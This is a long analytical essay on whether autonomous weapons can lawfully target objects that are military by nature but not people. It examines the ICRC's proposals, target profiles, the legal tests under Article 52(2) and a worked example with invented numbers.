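# Targeting Objects and Targeting People with Criteria Set in Advance

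## The claim and the law behind it

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence and need not use it. States agreed on rules for naval mines that explode on contact in 1907. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds and shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. More than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Armed forces also use munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, and systems on tanks that intercept incoming rockets. In each case, people decide beforehand what sort of thing the weapon may strike, and the weapon strikes whatever fits that description.

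States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An expert group there adopted a text by consensus in September 2026. A common argument in the debate is that autonomous weapons are acceptable against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and radars, but not against people.

### The ICRC's position of 2021

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war and helps to develop it. In its position paper on autonomous weapon systems, the ICRC (2021) asked states to adopt new binding rules, and two of its recommendations carry the argument. One would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", or anti-personnel autonomous weapons for short. The other would regulate the rest through a combination of limits: on the area,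 duration and number of strikes, on use where civilians are present, on human supervision, and on the type of target, for example by allowing only "military objectives by nature". Those are objects whose inherent character contributes to military action, such as a missile, a tank or a warship. (A further recommendation, to prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, applies to people and objects alike.)

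In 2021, the restriction to objects that are military by nature was only an example. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, includes it among the limits that a new treaty must contain.

The legal argument starts from the fact that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object or person will set it off, or exactly when and where. The law still requires a human to judge whether the attack is lawful, so the user has to judge this beforehand for everything that might trigger a strike. That is manageable when a target is lawful because of what it is. A warship will still be a warship in an hour, and its shape and sound differ from those of most civilian vessels. But whether a person is a lawful target depends on what he is doing, what he intends, and whether he is wounded or trying to surrender. People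 fight, surrender and react to wounds in too many ways for a standard description to cover, and a person's status can change within seconds, after the user has made the judgment and before the weapon strikes.

The moral half of the argument would hold even if sensors were perfect. In the ICRC's view, a weapon that kills people because they match a general description reduces human life to sensor data and removes the chance that someone will choose not to fire when the law would permit it. The ICRC also cites precedent, since most states have banned landmines that a person sets off but not mines meant for vehicles.

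The ICRC says that strikes on objects military by nature carry a lower risk of hitting something civilian than strikes on other objects, and it wants the remaining limits as well. About strikes on people, it says that realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations are "difficult to envisage", but it does not say that every such strike is illegal. One bad strike on a radar, or one imaginable lawful strike on a soldier, would therefore not refute the position. The position depends on how the two kinds of target compare across the situations that armed forces actually face.

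### Judging once and judging each time

In *Target profiles* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, Richard Moyes distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". A gunner who fires a shell chooses a place and time at which he believes the target will be there. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, and the machine uses its sensors to determine the place and time.

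The weapon needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers a strike. The profile may be as crude as a weight on a pressure plate or as specific as the sound of one class of ship. Moyes describes it as an approximation of what the user intends. A strike can go wrong because something else fits the profile (a false match), or because the right kind of target fits it but is no longer lawful to attack, though it was when the weapon was activated (a change of status). Better sensors help more with false matches than with changes of status.

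If a gunner picks out a tank and fires a missile that steers itself to that tank, the missile is not autonomous in this sense, because a person chose the target. Software that recommends targets to an officer also falls outside the definition because it applies no force.

Judgment fixed in advance is a human decision about what a weapon may strike, made when the weapon is designed or activated and not repeated for each strike. Suppose a drone operator is watching a truck that fighters have been using. If children climb into the back, she can hold fire. An officer who sends out a weapon to strike trucks of that shape is deciding about a whole category of trucks, so he has to allow for the possibility of children before he launches it.

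On the ICRC's reading, each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated. By then, the ICRC holds, the user must be satisfied that all possible strikes will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, including under foreseeable changes in circumstances. Few users could meet that standard over a large or busy area, so the ICRC concludes that the targets, the area and the time all need tight limits.

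Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, doubts that the user can finish verifying a target at that point. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object that the weapon is about to strike. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty is not met until someone or something has established which it is. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded a related dispute. The law requires that an attacker be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", and lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets can count as specific.

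Sari's reading fits the text better, since the text refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and not to their type. His reading also makes the problem harder, because there may be no human left to verify the target after activation. Either the machine has to do some of the verifying or a person has to stay involved. But on either reading, much the same practical question applies to any proposed target. How good is a match with the profile as evidence that this particular thing is lawful to attack at this moment?

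### Three rules of attack, two kinds of lawful target

The relevant law is international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to a war may fight. Three of its rules matter most here, and they bind the people who use a weapon, regardless of what the weapon can do.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that the user cannot aim at a specific military objective. According to the ICRC, launching a weapon that strikes troop carriers would be indiscriminate in an area where civilian vehicles could also be expected to trigger it, even if it hit only troop carriers.

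Proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Incidental harm means harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack aimed at a lawful target, so the deaths of soldiers, such as a tank's crew, do not count.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan or order an attack to take every feasible step to check that the target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules. Because of the duty to cancel or suspend, the ICRC holds that instructions issued beforehand are never a sufficient precaution on their own.

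Objects and people have separate definitions. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Of these four grounds, only nature concerns what the object is. A hotel where troops are staying qualifies by use, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may also qualify, but neither is military by nature. Any object that does not meet both conditions is a civilian object.

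Maya Brehm summarises the rules on attacking people in Article 36's policy note *Targeting people* (2019). Attackers may target members of a state's armed forces and those members of an organised armed group whose continuous function is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian and is protected from direct attack except while taking a direct part in hostilities. A fighter who has surrendered, been captured, or is defenceless through wounds or sickness is hors de combat (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. If in doubt about whether a person is protected, the attacker must presume that he is.

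The definitions fit the argument less neatly than its supporters suggest. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to an army, whether or not he is shooting at anyone, though lawyers dispute whether this holds at all times. That is closer to being military by nature than to the conduct test for civilians. A hotel, however, becomes a target only through what people do with it. Character and conduct therefore matter for both people and objects. The main difference is that a soldier can leave the fight, by signalling surrender or by being too badly hurt to continue, and the law then protects him at once.

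### Six test cases

Six cases make the comparison concrete.

The first case is an anti-ship missile heading for a warship. Judgment fixed in advance is easiest to accept here because the missile has nobody on board, few civilian objects move at its speed and on its course, and the defenders have very little time.

The second is an air-defence radar with soldiers working inside it. A munition that homes in on the radar's signal is aimed at an object that is military by nature, but the strike will probably kill the crew. In its 2021 paper, the ICRC calls the ethical concerns most acute for weapons aimed at persons and contrasts these with weapons aimed at "unmanned military objects such as missiles", and the crewed radar falls between the two.

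The third example is a tank, which is also military by nature and has a crew. It travels on roads and through villages, where a profile based on engine heat might match a bus.

The fourth case is a pickup truck used by fighters, which is not military by nature. It is a lawful target while the fighters are using it, but may not be an hour later. Sensor readings of the truck itself cannot distinguish it from an identical truck carrying a family out of the area on the same road.

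A soldier in a trench is the most favourable case for an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. He belongs to the enemy's army, he is at the front, and there may be no civilians for miles. But he may still be wounded or surrendering. The ICRC points out that a man laying down his rifle to raise his hands and a man about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor data.

The last is an armed person in a town. He could be a fighter, a civilian who has temporarily joined the fighting, a guard or a thief. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is taking part in hostilities if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for money. According to Brehm, detecting a firearm is not enough to make someone a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

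A ban on targeting people would rule out the soldier and the armed person as targets but still permit the pickup truck. The second recommendation, which restricts targets to objects that are military by nature, would rule out the truck too. The ICRC's position therefore contains two distinctions, one between people and objects, and the other between objects that are military by nature and those that are military only temporarily. These distinctions have different justifications, and the second could be right even if the first were wrong.

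### What a good line would do

The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people is good to the extent that it correctly separates cases that criteria set in advance can handle from cases they cannot, and grave moral wrongs from lesser ones.

The ICRC proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons on targets they have not specifically chosen with people who use other weapons on targets they have. This is a fairer standard for the first task than perfection, since soldiers with rifles make mistakes too. For each of the six cases, it therefore makes sense to ask whether someone deciding at the moment of the strike would have avoided an error that the profile would cause.

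The legal and moral questions may have different answers. A profile can probably handle the crewed radar well, but the attack still kills several people because a signal matched. If engineers built a sensor that reliably recognised surrender, much of the legal objection in the trench would disappear, but the moral objection would remain.

A line can also have merits other than accuracy. Moyes sees "a compelling simplicity" in a flat prohibition on profiling people as targets, and a subtle rule is worth less than a simple one if a lieutenant can't apply it. That is a reason to tolerate some cases on the wrong side of the line, though how many depends on how bad they are.

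## How a criterion set in advance becomes a strike

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles as they move through a district at night, using a munition that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Article 36 uses a weapon like this to show what can go wrong. The process has five steps: the commander starts with a legal category, engineers choose something observable to represent it, they set a threshold on a sensor, the sensor registers a match, and the weapon strikes. People complete the first three steps before launch. At each step, some information is lost that a person on the spot might have used.

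### From the legal category to the strike

To be a military objective, an object must contribute to military action, and destroying it must offer a military advantage. The commander replaces this test with a type of object, enemy armoured vehicles, and assumes that every such vehicle will pass the test whenever the weapon finds it. This assumption is usually safe for tanks. But the ICRC points out that the advantage from destroying an object changes with the wider battle, even for identical objects. A tank company on its way to an offensive would fit the same profile a week later, when it was cut off and out of fuel, though destroying it may then offer less advantage.

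Engineers then need something that a sensor can register. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from 2024, lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. The list does not include hostility, so engineers have to find a physical trait that usually goes with it. Some traits match the intended category closely. According to Article 36, a profile based on the sound of one particular enemy ship will match few other things. An anti-personnel mine with a pressure plate is far less selective. It measures only pressure, so "enemy soldier" becomes "anything that weighs more than 10 kilograms", which includes civilians, animals and cars.

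Sari contrasts two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, compares any radar signal it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on the source if they match. That signal is the feature that defines the target category. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software trained to recognise types of target. In standard use the operator assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari asks what would happen if an operator sent such a weapon to find air-defence vehicles and artillery by itself. It would rely on learned features of appearance, and its reliability would depend on how well those features matched the legally relevant facts. Article 36 adds that, with machine learning, people may be unable to work out which features trigger recognition, and a false match may look nothing like the target to a person.

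For people, the stand-ins would be things like contours, features and gestures. Brehm's note for Article 36 distinguishes two difficulties. Such categories may not correspond to the legal ones, however well the sensor works, and the evidence that a particular person belongs to the category may be too weak.

Engineers then set the threshold that triggers the weapon. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off at about 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine at about 150, so this setting accounts for much of the difference between the two weapons. In talks on anti-vehicle mines, states worried that sensitive fuses would bring the threshold too close to a person's weight. Any setting involves a trade-off between missing targets and responding to the wrong objects. If a munition responds only to the hottest engines, it will miss some tanks, but if engineers relax the setting, it will start to respond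 to buses. Testing a heat sensor only on armoured vehicles can hide this problem, because it doesn't show what else the sensor detects, which the commander also needs to know.

A threshold also sets how much doubt is acceptable, and states disagree about that. In Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway requires that a target be more likely than not lawful, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks the search for a single figure is misguided, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. A pilot can take a second look when a school is nearby, but the munition applies the same threshold everywhere unless someone foresaw the school and found a way for the sensor to detect it. The munition also detonates in the same way whether a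 reading barely crosses the threshold or clears it easily.

Weather, darkness and electronic interference can shift the sensor readings that are matched against the criterion, and the enemy has good reason to make tanks and lorries look like each other. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Even an error rate measured accurately on a test range may therefore understate the rate in war.

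Finally, the weapon strikes at a place and time that nobody chose. The profile describes the target, but the blast also reaches whatever is around it. Article 36 notes that a larger warhead makes it more important for the commander to know the target's immediate surroundings. He cannot know them in detail if he does not know where the warhead will land.

### Three different failures

The heat-seeking munition could hit a bus with a hot engine, which would be a false match. If the commander has set it to strike trucks as well, it could hit one that was carrying troops to the front at launch but has since gone back to its civilian owner, which would be a change of status. It could also hit the tank the commander intended and kill a family in the house beside it. Their deaths would be incidental harm.

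These failures need different remedies. A better sensor or a place with fewer lookalikes might have spared the bus but not the truck, which fitted the profile correctly both times. Incidental harm can occur even when the sensor, the software and the legal classification are all correct, because it depends on who or what is near the target.

To deal with changes of status, the ICRC's legal analysis would limit autonomous weapons to targets "whose legal classification will likely remain stable" between activation and strike. The word "likely" means that this stability requirement tolerates some risk of change. It leaves the other two failures to other rules, since a tank's classification is as stable in a market town as in the desert. A 2019 ICRC statement, quoted by Article 36, is broader and requires planning assumptions to have "continuing validity until the execution of the attack". Those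 assumptions include who is likely to be near the target, so the broader requirement also covers incidental harm.

Whether a change of status causes harm also depends on what the sensor can detect. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. Switching off a radar does not make it civilian, but a weapon can evidently respond to some events after launch. A change of status is dangerous when it leaves the sensor's readings the same. Sari cites a case from the British manual, an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective once the unit deploys elsewhere. The building may look the same from the air. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering can also look unchanged.

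The attacker must also judge whether incidental harm would be excessive, which means estimating how many civilians will be near the target. That number depends on where and when the strike happens, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment until the weapon has picked out a particular target. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send what it detects back to a human, which would almost certainly slow the attack down. The weapon itself could weigh the harm against the military advantage, though he considers current AI incapable of such judgments. Or the weapon could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its military use.

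Breaking off an attack requires a second profile, for things that should stop it. The usual example is a weapon that holds fire if it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible. Its more basic objection is that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas such a weapon would spare only what it recognised as protected. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because a protected object can appear there in only a few ways, which engineers can list.

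### What people can decide beforehand

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. With a rule, lawmakers decide it before anyone acts, for example by setting a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, someone decides afterwards whether a particular driver's speed was reasonable.

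Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of how complex the command is. A speed limit with fifty clauses for fog, ice and heavy lorries could still be a rule. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), he treats both questions largely as matters of information, asking how much work it takes to settle the details and who has to do it.

A target profile is a rule in Kaplow's sense. Much of the law of attack consists of standards, with phrases such as "excessive" and "in the circumstances ruling at the time" that get their content only from a particular case. To build an autonomous weapon is therefore to turn a standard into a rule. Artificial intelligence can make the rule far more detailed than a pressure plate allows, but people still have to settle its content before the strike. (A weapon that revised its own profile in flight would be an exception, though not a reassuring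 one, because the commander would have approved a different profile from the one it used.)

Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. A speed limit catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty motorway, but not a reckless one who stays just below it in fog. The same errors occur when a target profile matches a bus or fails to match a tank.

Applying a rule still requires facts about the present. A police officer has to measure the car's speed, and the Harpy has to detect a signal. People must decide in advance which facts will count and make sure that a sensor can register them. That is feasible for a missile approaching a ship, where speed, course and radar signature cover most of what an officer would want to know. It is much harder for an armed man in a town, because there is no obvious limit to the facts that could be relevant, and sensors cannot detect many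 of them, such as why he is carrying the weapon.

Targeting differs from traffic law in two ways that favour leaving judgment until later. A court applies a standard after the driver has acted, but a person who reconsiders a target just before the strike can still prevent the harm. A driver can also appeal an unjust fine, whereas a strike cannot be undone. An error rate that is tolerable for a speed limit may therefore be intolerable for a target profile.

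### A calculation with invented numbers

How often a profile leads to an unlawful strike depends on more than the quality of the sensor. The numbers below are invented and don't describe a real weapon.

Imagine a weapon that watches a road for enemy trucks. Let p be the share of lawful targets among the trucks in view, s the chance that a lawful target produces a match, and f the chance that any other truck produces one. Then:

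share of matches that are lawful = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that s is 0.95 and f is 0.05. If 2,000 trucks pass and only 5% of them are lawful targets, the weapon matches 95 of the 100 lawful targets and 95 of the 1,900 other trucks, so only 50% of its matches are lawful targets. On a road where 95% of the 2,000 trucks are lawful targets, the same weapon with the same sensor matches 1,805 of the 1,900 lawful targets and 5 of the 100 other trucks, so 99.7% of its matches are lawful targets. Article 36 likewise says that the probability that a single heat-seeking strike hits a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

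If 5% of the people in view were lawful targets and the sensor had the same error rates, half of the matches would again be wrong. On the first road, or in the corresponding crowd, a match alone would not meet even the Norwegian test of "more likely than not".

A truck that was a lawful target at activation may also stop being one before the strike. If lawful targets lose that status at a constant rate r per minute, the chance that one is still lawful after t minutes is exp(−rt). After 10 minutes, that chance is 99.9% if r is 0.0001 (one target in ten thousand each minute) and 82% if r is 0.02 (about one in fifty). Multiplying this chance by the share of strikes aimed at something that was lawful at activation gives the share that hit something still lawful to attack.

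| Share of lawful targets in view (p) | Status stable (r = 0.0001) | Status unstable (r = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 41% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 82% |

Cutting the sensor's false-match rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of lawful matches on the civilian road from 50% to 91%. On the military road, even a poor sensor with a false-match rate of 20% would reach 99%. The poor sensor would be forty times as likely as the improved one to match any given civilian truck, but a smaller share of its strikes would be mistakes because the military road has so few civilian trucks. Where status is unstable, the share of lawful matches could not exceed 82% even if the sensor made no false matches.

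That ceiling assumes that the sensor cannot detect changes of status. If it detected nine changes in ten and the weapon then held fire, the ceiling would rise from 82% to about 98%. The ceiling therefore depends on the rate of changes that the sensor misses, which could be low even for a target whose status changes often, if those changes are visible.

The calculation also assumes that errors and changes of status are independent of each other and from one target to the next, but in war they often occur together. If a profile wrongly matches one bus as a tank, it will probably do the same with every bus of that model. The first explosion may wound half a platoon and lead the other half to surrender, so r can rise sharply just before the second strike. Even when errors are independent, the risk of an error grows with the number of strikes. At 99.7%, a weapon that strikes twenty times has about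 a 5% chance of at least one false match, which is one reason why Article 36 wants commanders to control the number of strikes as well as their force. None of these percentages includes incidental harm, so a strike counted as lawful in this calculation could still kill everyone in a neighbouring house.

A commander can limit the area to a place where p is high and limit the time to keep t short.

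He can also try to raise p by keeping everyone else out. The CCW already allows certain landmines only inside a marked perimeter that soldiers monitor, with fences or other means to exclude civilians. If the fence collapses or the guards flee, p falls but the mines remain active. Brehm, in her note for Article 36, calls such measures "work-arounds" and worries about their long-term effect. Anyone still inside the zone may have to show that he is not a target, although the law requires the attacker to show that a person is one. A high p makes the strikes safer only if it reflects who is actually in the zone, rather than an assumption about who should have left.

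The formulas use p and r, not the words "object" and "person". Someone who uses those words to decide where autonomous weapons are acceptable is treating them as stand-ins for p and r, much as an engineer uses engine heat as a stand-in for a tank. The stand-in works well for a missile approaching a warship, where p is high and r is close to zero, and for the armed person in a town, where p is low and r is high. It fails for the fighters' pickup truck, which is an object but has a p and an r much like that person's. The soldier in the trench falls in between, because p may be nearly as high for him as for the missile, but r rises sharply once people start shooting at him.

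## What "military by nature" settles and what it leaves open

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which would exclude a pickup truck used by fighters. The phrase comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The effect of the restriction depends on how many of the article's requirements an object can meet by its nature alone.

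### Two tests and four routes

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it passes both a contribution test and an advantage test. It can pass the first by its nature, location, purpose or use. It passes the second if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to *Military Objectives* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, this definition is also part of customary law, so it binds states that never ratified the Protocol and applies in civil wars.

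An object can pass the contribution test and still fail the advantage test. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (Gill, Geiß and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an internet router that carries military traffic. If an attacker destroys it and the network immediately sends the data by another path, the attacker gains nothing. Gill's group was a panel of more than twenty lawyers, including Sari, working for the International Law Association.

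An object is military by nature if its intrinsic character contributes to military action. A missile launching site qualifies, and so does a military aircraft in a hangar, since Gill and colleagues do not require that anyone be flying it.

Land is the usual example of an objective by location. Dinstein's *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus in Bello* mentions a mountain pass and a spit of land that controls the entrance to a harbour, and also includes a merchant ship anchored in a military port. According to the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location*, the pass qualifies only if it contributes to military action and taking or destroying it brings an advantage.

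Purpose means intended future use. In 1982 Britain sent troops and equipment to the Falklands on merchant ships, under an order that let the government call on British merchant vessels in general. Each ship became a military objective by use once it was carrying troops. But Gill and colleagues argue that the order did not make the whole merchant fleet a target by purpose. An attacker had to be able to establish which ships the government would take, because evidence of purpose must concern a specific object, not a class of objects. A target profile describes a class, so it seems that autonomous weapons can hardly ever target objects on the basis of purpose.

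People misjudge purpose too. In 1944 the Allies bombed the abbey of Monte Cassino, partly because they assumed that no army would pass up such a good observation point. The Germans had stayed out of it, and Dinstein treats the case as a warning against inferring an enemy's intentions from what would be useful to the enemy.

The taxis of the Marne are the classic example of objects that became military objectives through their use. The French army commandeered them in September 1914 to take reserves to the front, and they were military objectives for as long as they did so. A sensor that measured only shape and engine heat could not have distinguished a taxi carrying reserves from the same taxi carrying paying passengers the day before.

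### The case for a limit

The ICRC gives two main reasons for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. One is that the military role of these objects is more stable. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions is a target only while it serves the army, whereas a tank's contribution to military action is "less variable and less context-dependent". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries military personnel but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes.

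The other reason is that military objects are easier to recognise. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine is unlikely to respond to a merchant ship. But a weapon intended for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well respond to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

In a 2025 paper, the ICRC described the risk of striking a civilian object as "lower" for targets that are military by nature, and in a 2026 paper it called the risk "significantly lower". Neither paper estimates how much lower the risk is.

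The argument from stability is strong. A bus used by an army may be back in civilian service within a week, but a tank will not be. A rule that excludes buses altogether therefore removes a problem that better sensors cannot.

An enemy submarine is easy to tell from a merchant ship, but harder to tell from a neutral country's submarine of the same class. Both submarines are military by nature and may sound alike. On land, Russia and Ukraine both field tanks of the Soviet T-72 family. An object's nature does not include its owner, so a commander who has limited his weapon to tanks still has to find a way to limit it to the enemy's tanks.

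The rule on doubt also seems to favour the limit. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a house, a school or another normally civilian object is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. According to Dinstein, states voted down an exception for places where the opposing armies are in contact. There is no such presumption for a tank, and the ICRC counts this as another reason why attacking other targets requires more of the attacker. But the presumption applies to the object actually in front of the weapon. It still covers a bus that triggers a profile meant for tanks, and restricting the weapon to tanks does not resolve any doubt about what the sensor detected.

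### Which objects belong on the list

The ICRC's fairly short list of objects that are military by nature consists of weapons, the armed forces' radars and the usual military vehicles, such as warships, fighter jets, tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Dinstein's much longer list includes arms factories, power plants that serve the military, main railway lines and major motorways with their bridges. He even thinks an attacker may treat an intercity train as a military objective if nothing visible from the air shows that the passengers are civilians.

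Dinstein's list also includes individual members of the armed forces, so his use of "military by nature" covers people as well as objects. The ICRC therefore needs its separate ban on anti-personnel weapons to distinguish the two.

The effect of limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature depends on which objects count, and lawyers disagree about bridges. Dinstein considers a bridge that carries a major motorway military by nature, and thinks most other bridges qualify as military objectives in some other way. He disagrees with lawyers who compare a bridge to a school, a civilian object that becomes a target only in particular circumstances. The ICRC does not count a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross as military by nature, so its limit would bar an autonomous weapon from striking it. An army that followed Dinstein could accept the same limit and still use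 the weapon against every motorway bridge in the country.

Most of the experts who drafted Harvard's 2009 manual on air and missile warfare thought that some objects, such as railways, roads and oil depots, become military by nature only in certain circumstances. The ICRC objected that an inherent characteristic cannot be temporary. Gill and colleagues agreed unanimously that the law has no subcategory for objects that are only sometimes military by nature, and that these objects belong under the separate criterion of use.

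They were right to reject it, at least for autonomous weapons. The ICRC prefers objects that are military by nature because their status tends to last, and a category that included temporary cases would lose that benefit. The narrower list still includes awkward cases. The Harvard manual counts ministries of defence and arms factories as military by nature at all times, but a ministry of defence, though a stable target, may look like any other office block from the air. A mountain pass is stable and easy to find but is not military by nature, and there is little need for an autonomous weapon to attack it because a gunner can aim at a fixed place. Being military by nature is therefore a proxy for being stable and recognisable. The proxy works well for the ICRC's short list but poorly for Dinstein's, so a treaty that used the phrase without a list would leave much of the argument for later.

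### Whether nature alone proves an advantage

Suppose a weapon has correctly identified an enemy tank. The tank's nature satisfies the contribution test, but lawyers disagree about whether it also satisfies the advantage test.

Dinstein holds that an inherently military object is "automatically" a legitimate target. He quotes a textbook by Marco Sassòli and Antoine Bouvier, who cannot imagine an object that contributes to one side's military action but whose loss would bring the other side no advantage. In Dinstein's view, a barracks remains a target even when empty.

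Gill and colleagues reject this reasoning for objects that qualify by location, purpose or use. The group split over objects that are military by nature, with some members thinking that an advantage could arguably follow almost automatically and others disagreeing. The group agreed that the advantage test depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, not on a hypothetical future, and that classifying objects wholesale in advance would "negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

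The drafting history does little to clarify what a "definite" advantage is. Gill and colleagues report that, according to the official 1987 commentary, the negotiators considered and rejected "distinct", "direct", "clear", "immediate", "obvious", "specific" and "substantial" before choosing "definite". The working group's rapporteur added that he was not very clear why. Gill and colleagues, like Dinstein, cite a reading on which the advantage must be concrete and perceptible rather than hypothetical or speculative.

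The ICRC takes a middle position. It says that attacking any object is unlawful once destroying it no longer offers a definite advantage, and it makes no exception for tanks. It also quotes Gill's group on the duty to keep validating a target, but it exempts, "to some extent", objects that are military by nature from the ban on classifying things in advance. The quoted passage contains no such exemption. The ICRC needs the exemption because its proposal works only if a commander can assume at launch that an enemy tank will be worth destroying when the weapon finds it.

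The assumption is sound for most tanks, whichever side is right about the law. On the reading above, an advantage is "definite" if it is real, even if it is small. An enemy with a working tank can use it tomorrow, even if it is parked today. The disagreement matters more when the enemy can no longer use the object, or when the advantage is so slight that modest harm to civilians would outweigh it.

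### Tanks, ambulances, decoys and shared radars

An abandoned tank is still military by nature, for the same reason as the aircraft in its hangar. Destroying it brings an advantage if the enemy might tow it away and repair it, but it is hard to see what anyone gains if the tank has burned out or lies well behind the attacker's own lines. Destroying a captured tank with the attacker's own soldiers inside would only help the enemy.

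Whether a weapon makes these mistakes depends partly on its sensor. A munition that homes in on engine heat will probably pass over an abandoned tank with a cold engine, while one that recognises shapes may strike it. Neither could detect that a tank had been captured, because its heat and shape would be the same. A commander can reduce the risk by keeping the weapon away from areas where his own side drives captured vehicles, if he knows where those areas are.

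Buildings can lose their military character. Gill and colleagues say, for example, that a deserted barracks that now houses refugees is no longer a military objective unless its purpose or location makes it one. This is compatible with Dinstein's claim that an empty barracks remains a target, but a weapon with a stored picture of the building would need some way to detect the people who had moved in.

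Medical vehicles pose a more serious problem for the by-nature limit because they can look entirely military. Armies convert armoured personnel carriers, which are on the ICRC's list, into ambulances. The ICRC (2017) notes that the law has protected medical units in war since the Geneva Convention of 1864. The protection covers both military and civilian medical transport. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected Objects and Property* traces the modern rule to both Additional Protocols and to customary law.

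Lawyers exempt medical vehicles from attack in different ways. The Harvard manual leaves medical transport out of its list of military vehicles, whereas Dinstein includes military vehicles "of all types" in his and then exempts medical units from attack. An engineer would find Dinstein's approach easier to follow, because the profile for a personnel carrier will also match the ambulance, so something other than the profile has to stop the strike. Article 36's doubts about weapons meant to recognise ambulances are stronger here, because the ambulance and the target may share a hull and an engine.

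Decoys raise the opposite problem because they only appear to be military. If an attacker wastes a munition on a dummy tank in an empty field, the tank's legal classification hardly matters, since no civilian is hurt. Civilians are in danger when an enemy puts a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar on the roof of a block of flats. The ICRC requires the user to understand how the weapon reacts to such spoofing before activating it. A munition that responds only to the signal cannot take the flats into account. Enemies deceive human operators too, but an operator who sees flats on his screen has a reason to doubt the signal.

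Radars that serve civil air traffic are harder to classify. Two radars might both guide airliners and feed the same air-defence network. An airport built one, and its operators now pass the data to the air force. The air force built the other and lets civilian controllers use it. The airport's radar is a military objective by use and the air force's by nature, so the ICRC's limit would bar autonomous weapons from striking the first but allow them to strike the second. Losing either radar could leave controllers unable to see the same airliners.

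The law has no separate category for objects with both military and civilian functions. According to Gill and colleagues, the prevailing view is that the whole object becomes a lawful target once its military use meets the definition of a military objective, even if its use is mostly civilian. The group thinks that an attacker must then count the loss of the civilian function as incidental harm. It acknowledges the opposing view of W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, that damage to a military objective does not count as incidental harm, even if civilians relied on it. If Parks were right, an attacker striking a radar used for both military purposes and civilian air traffic could disregard the loss of civilian air-traffic control. The group's view fits better with a rule meant to limit harm to civilians.

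On either view, a munition cannot determine from a radar's pulses where the radar sends its data. The people who compile the weapon's library of hostile signals would have to know beforehand which radars civilians depend on, and keep that information up to date.

### A radar beside a clinic

Excessive harm to nearby civilians makes an attack unlawful even when nobody disputes that the target is lawful, as the ICRC's casebook points out.

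Suppose a commander planning an air raid first sends several munitions over a district to destroy the mobile radars there. He expects to find four. One crew has parked its radar beside a clinic with thirty patients. This radar belongs to the enemy, serves no civil purpose, and matches the profile exactly.

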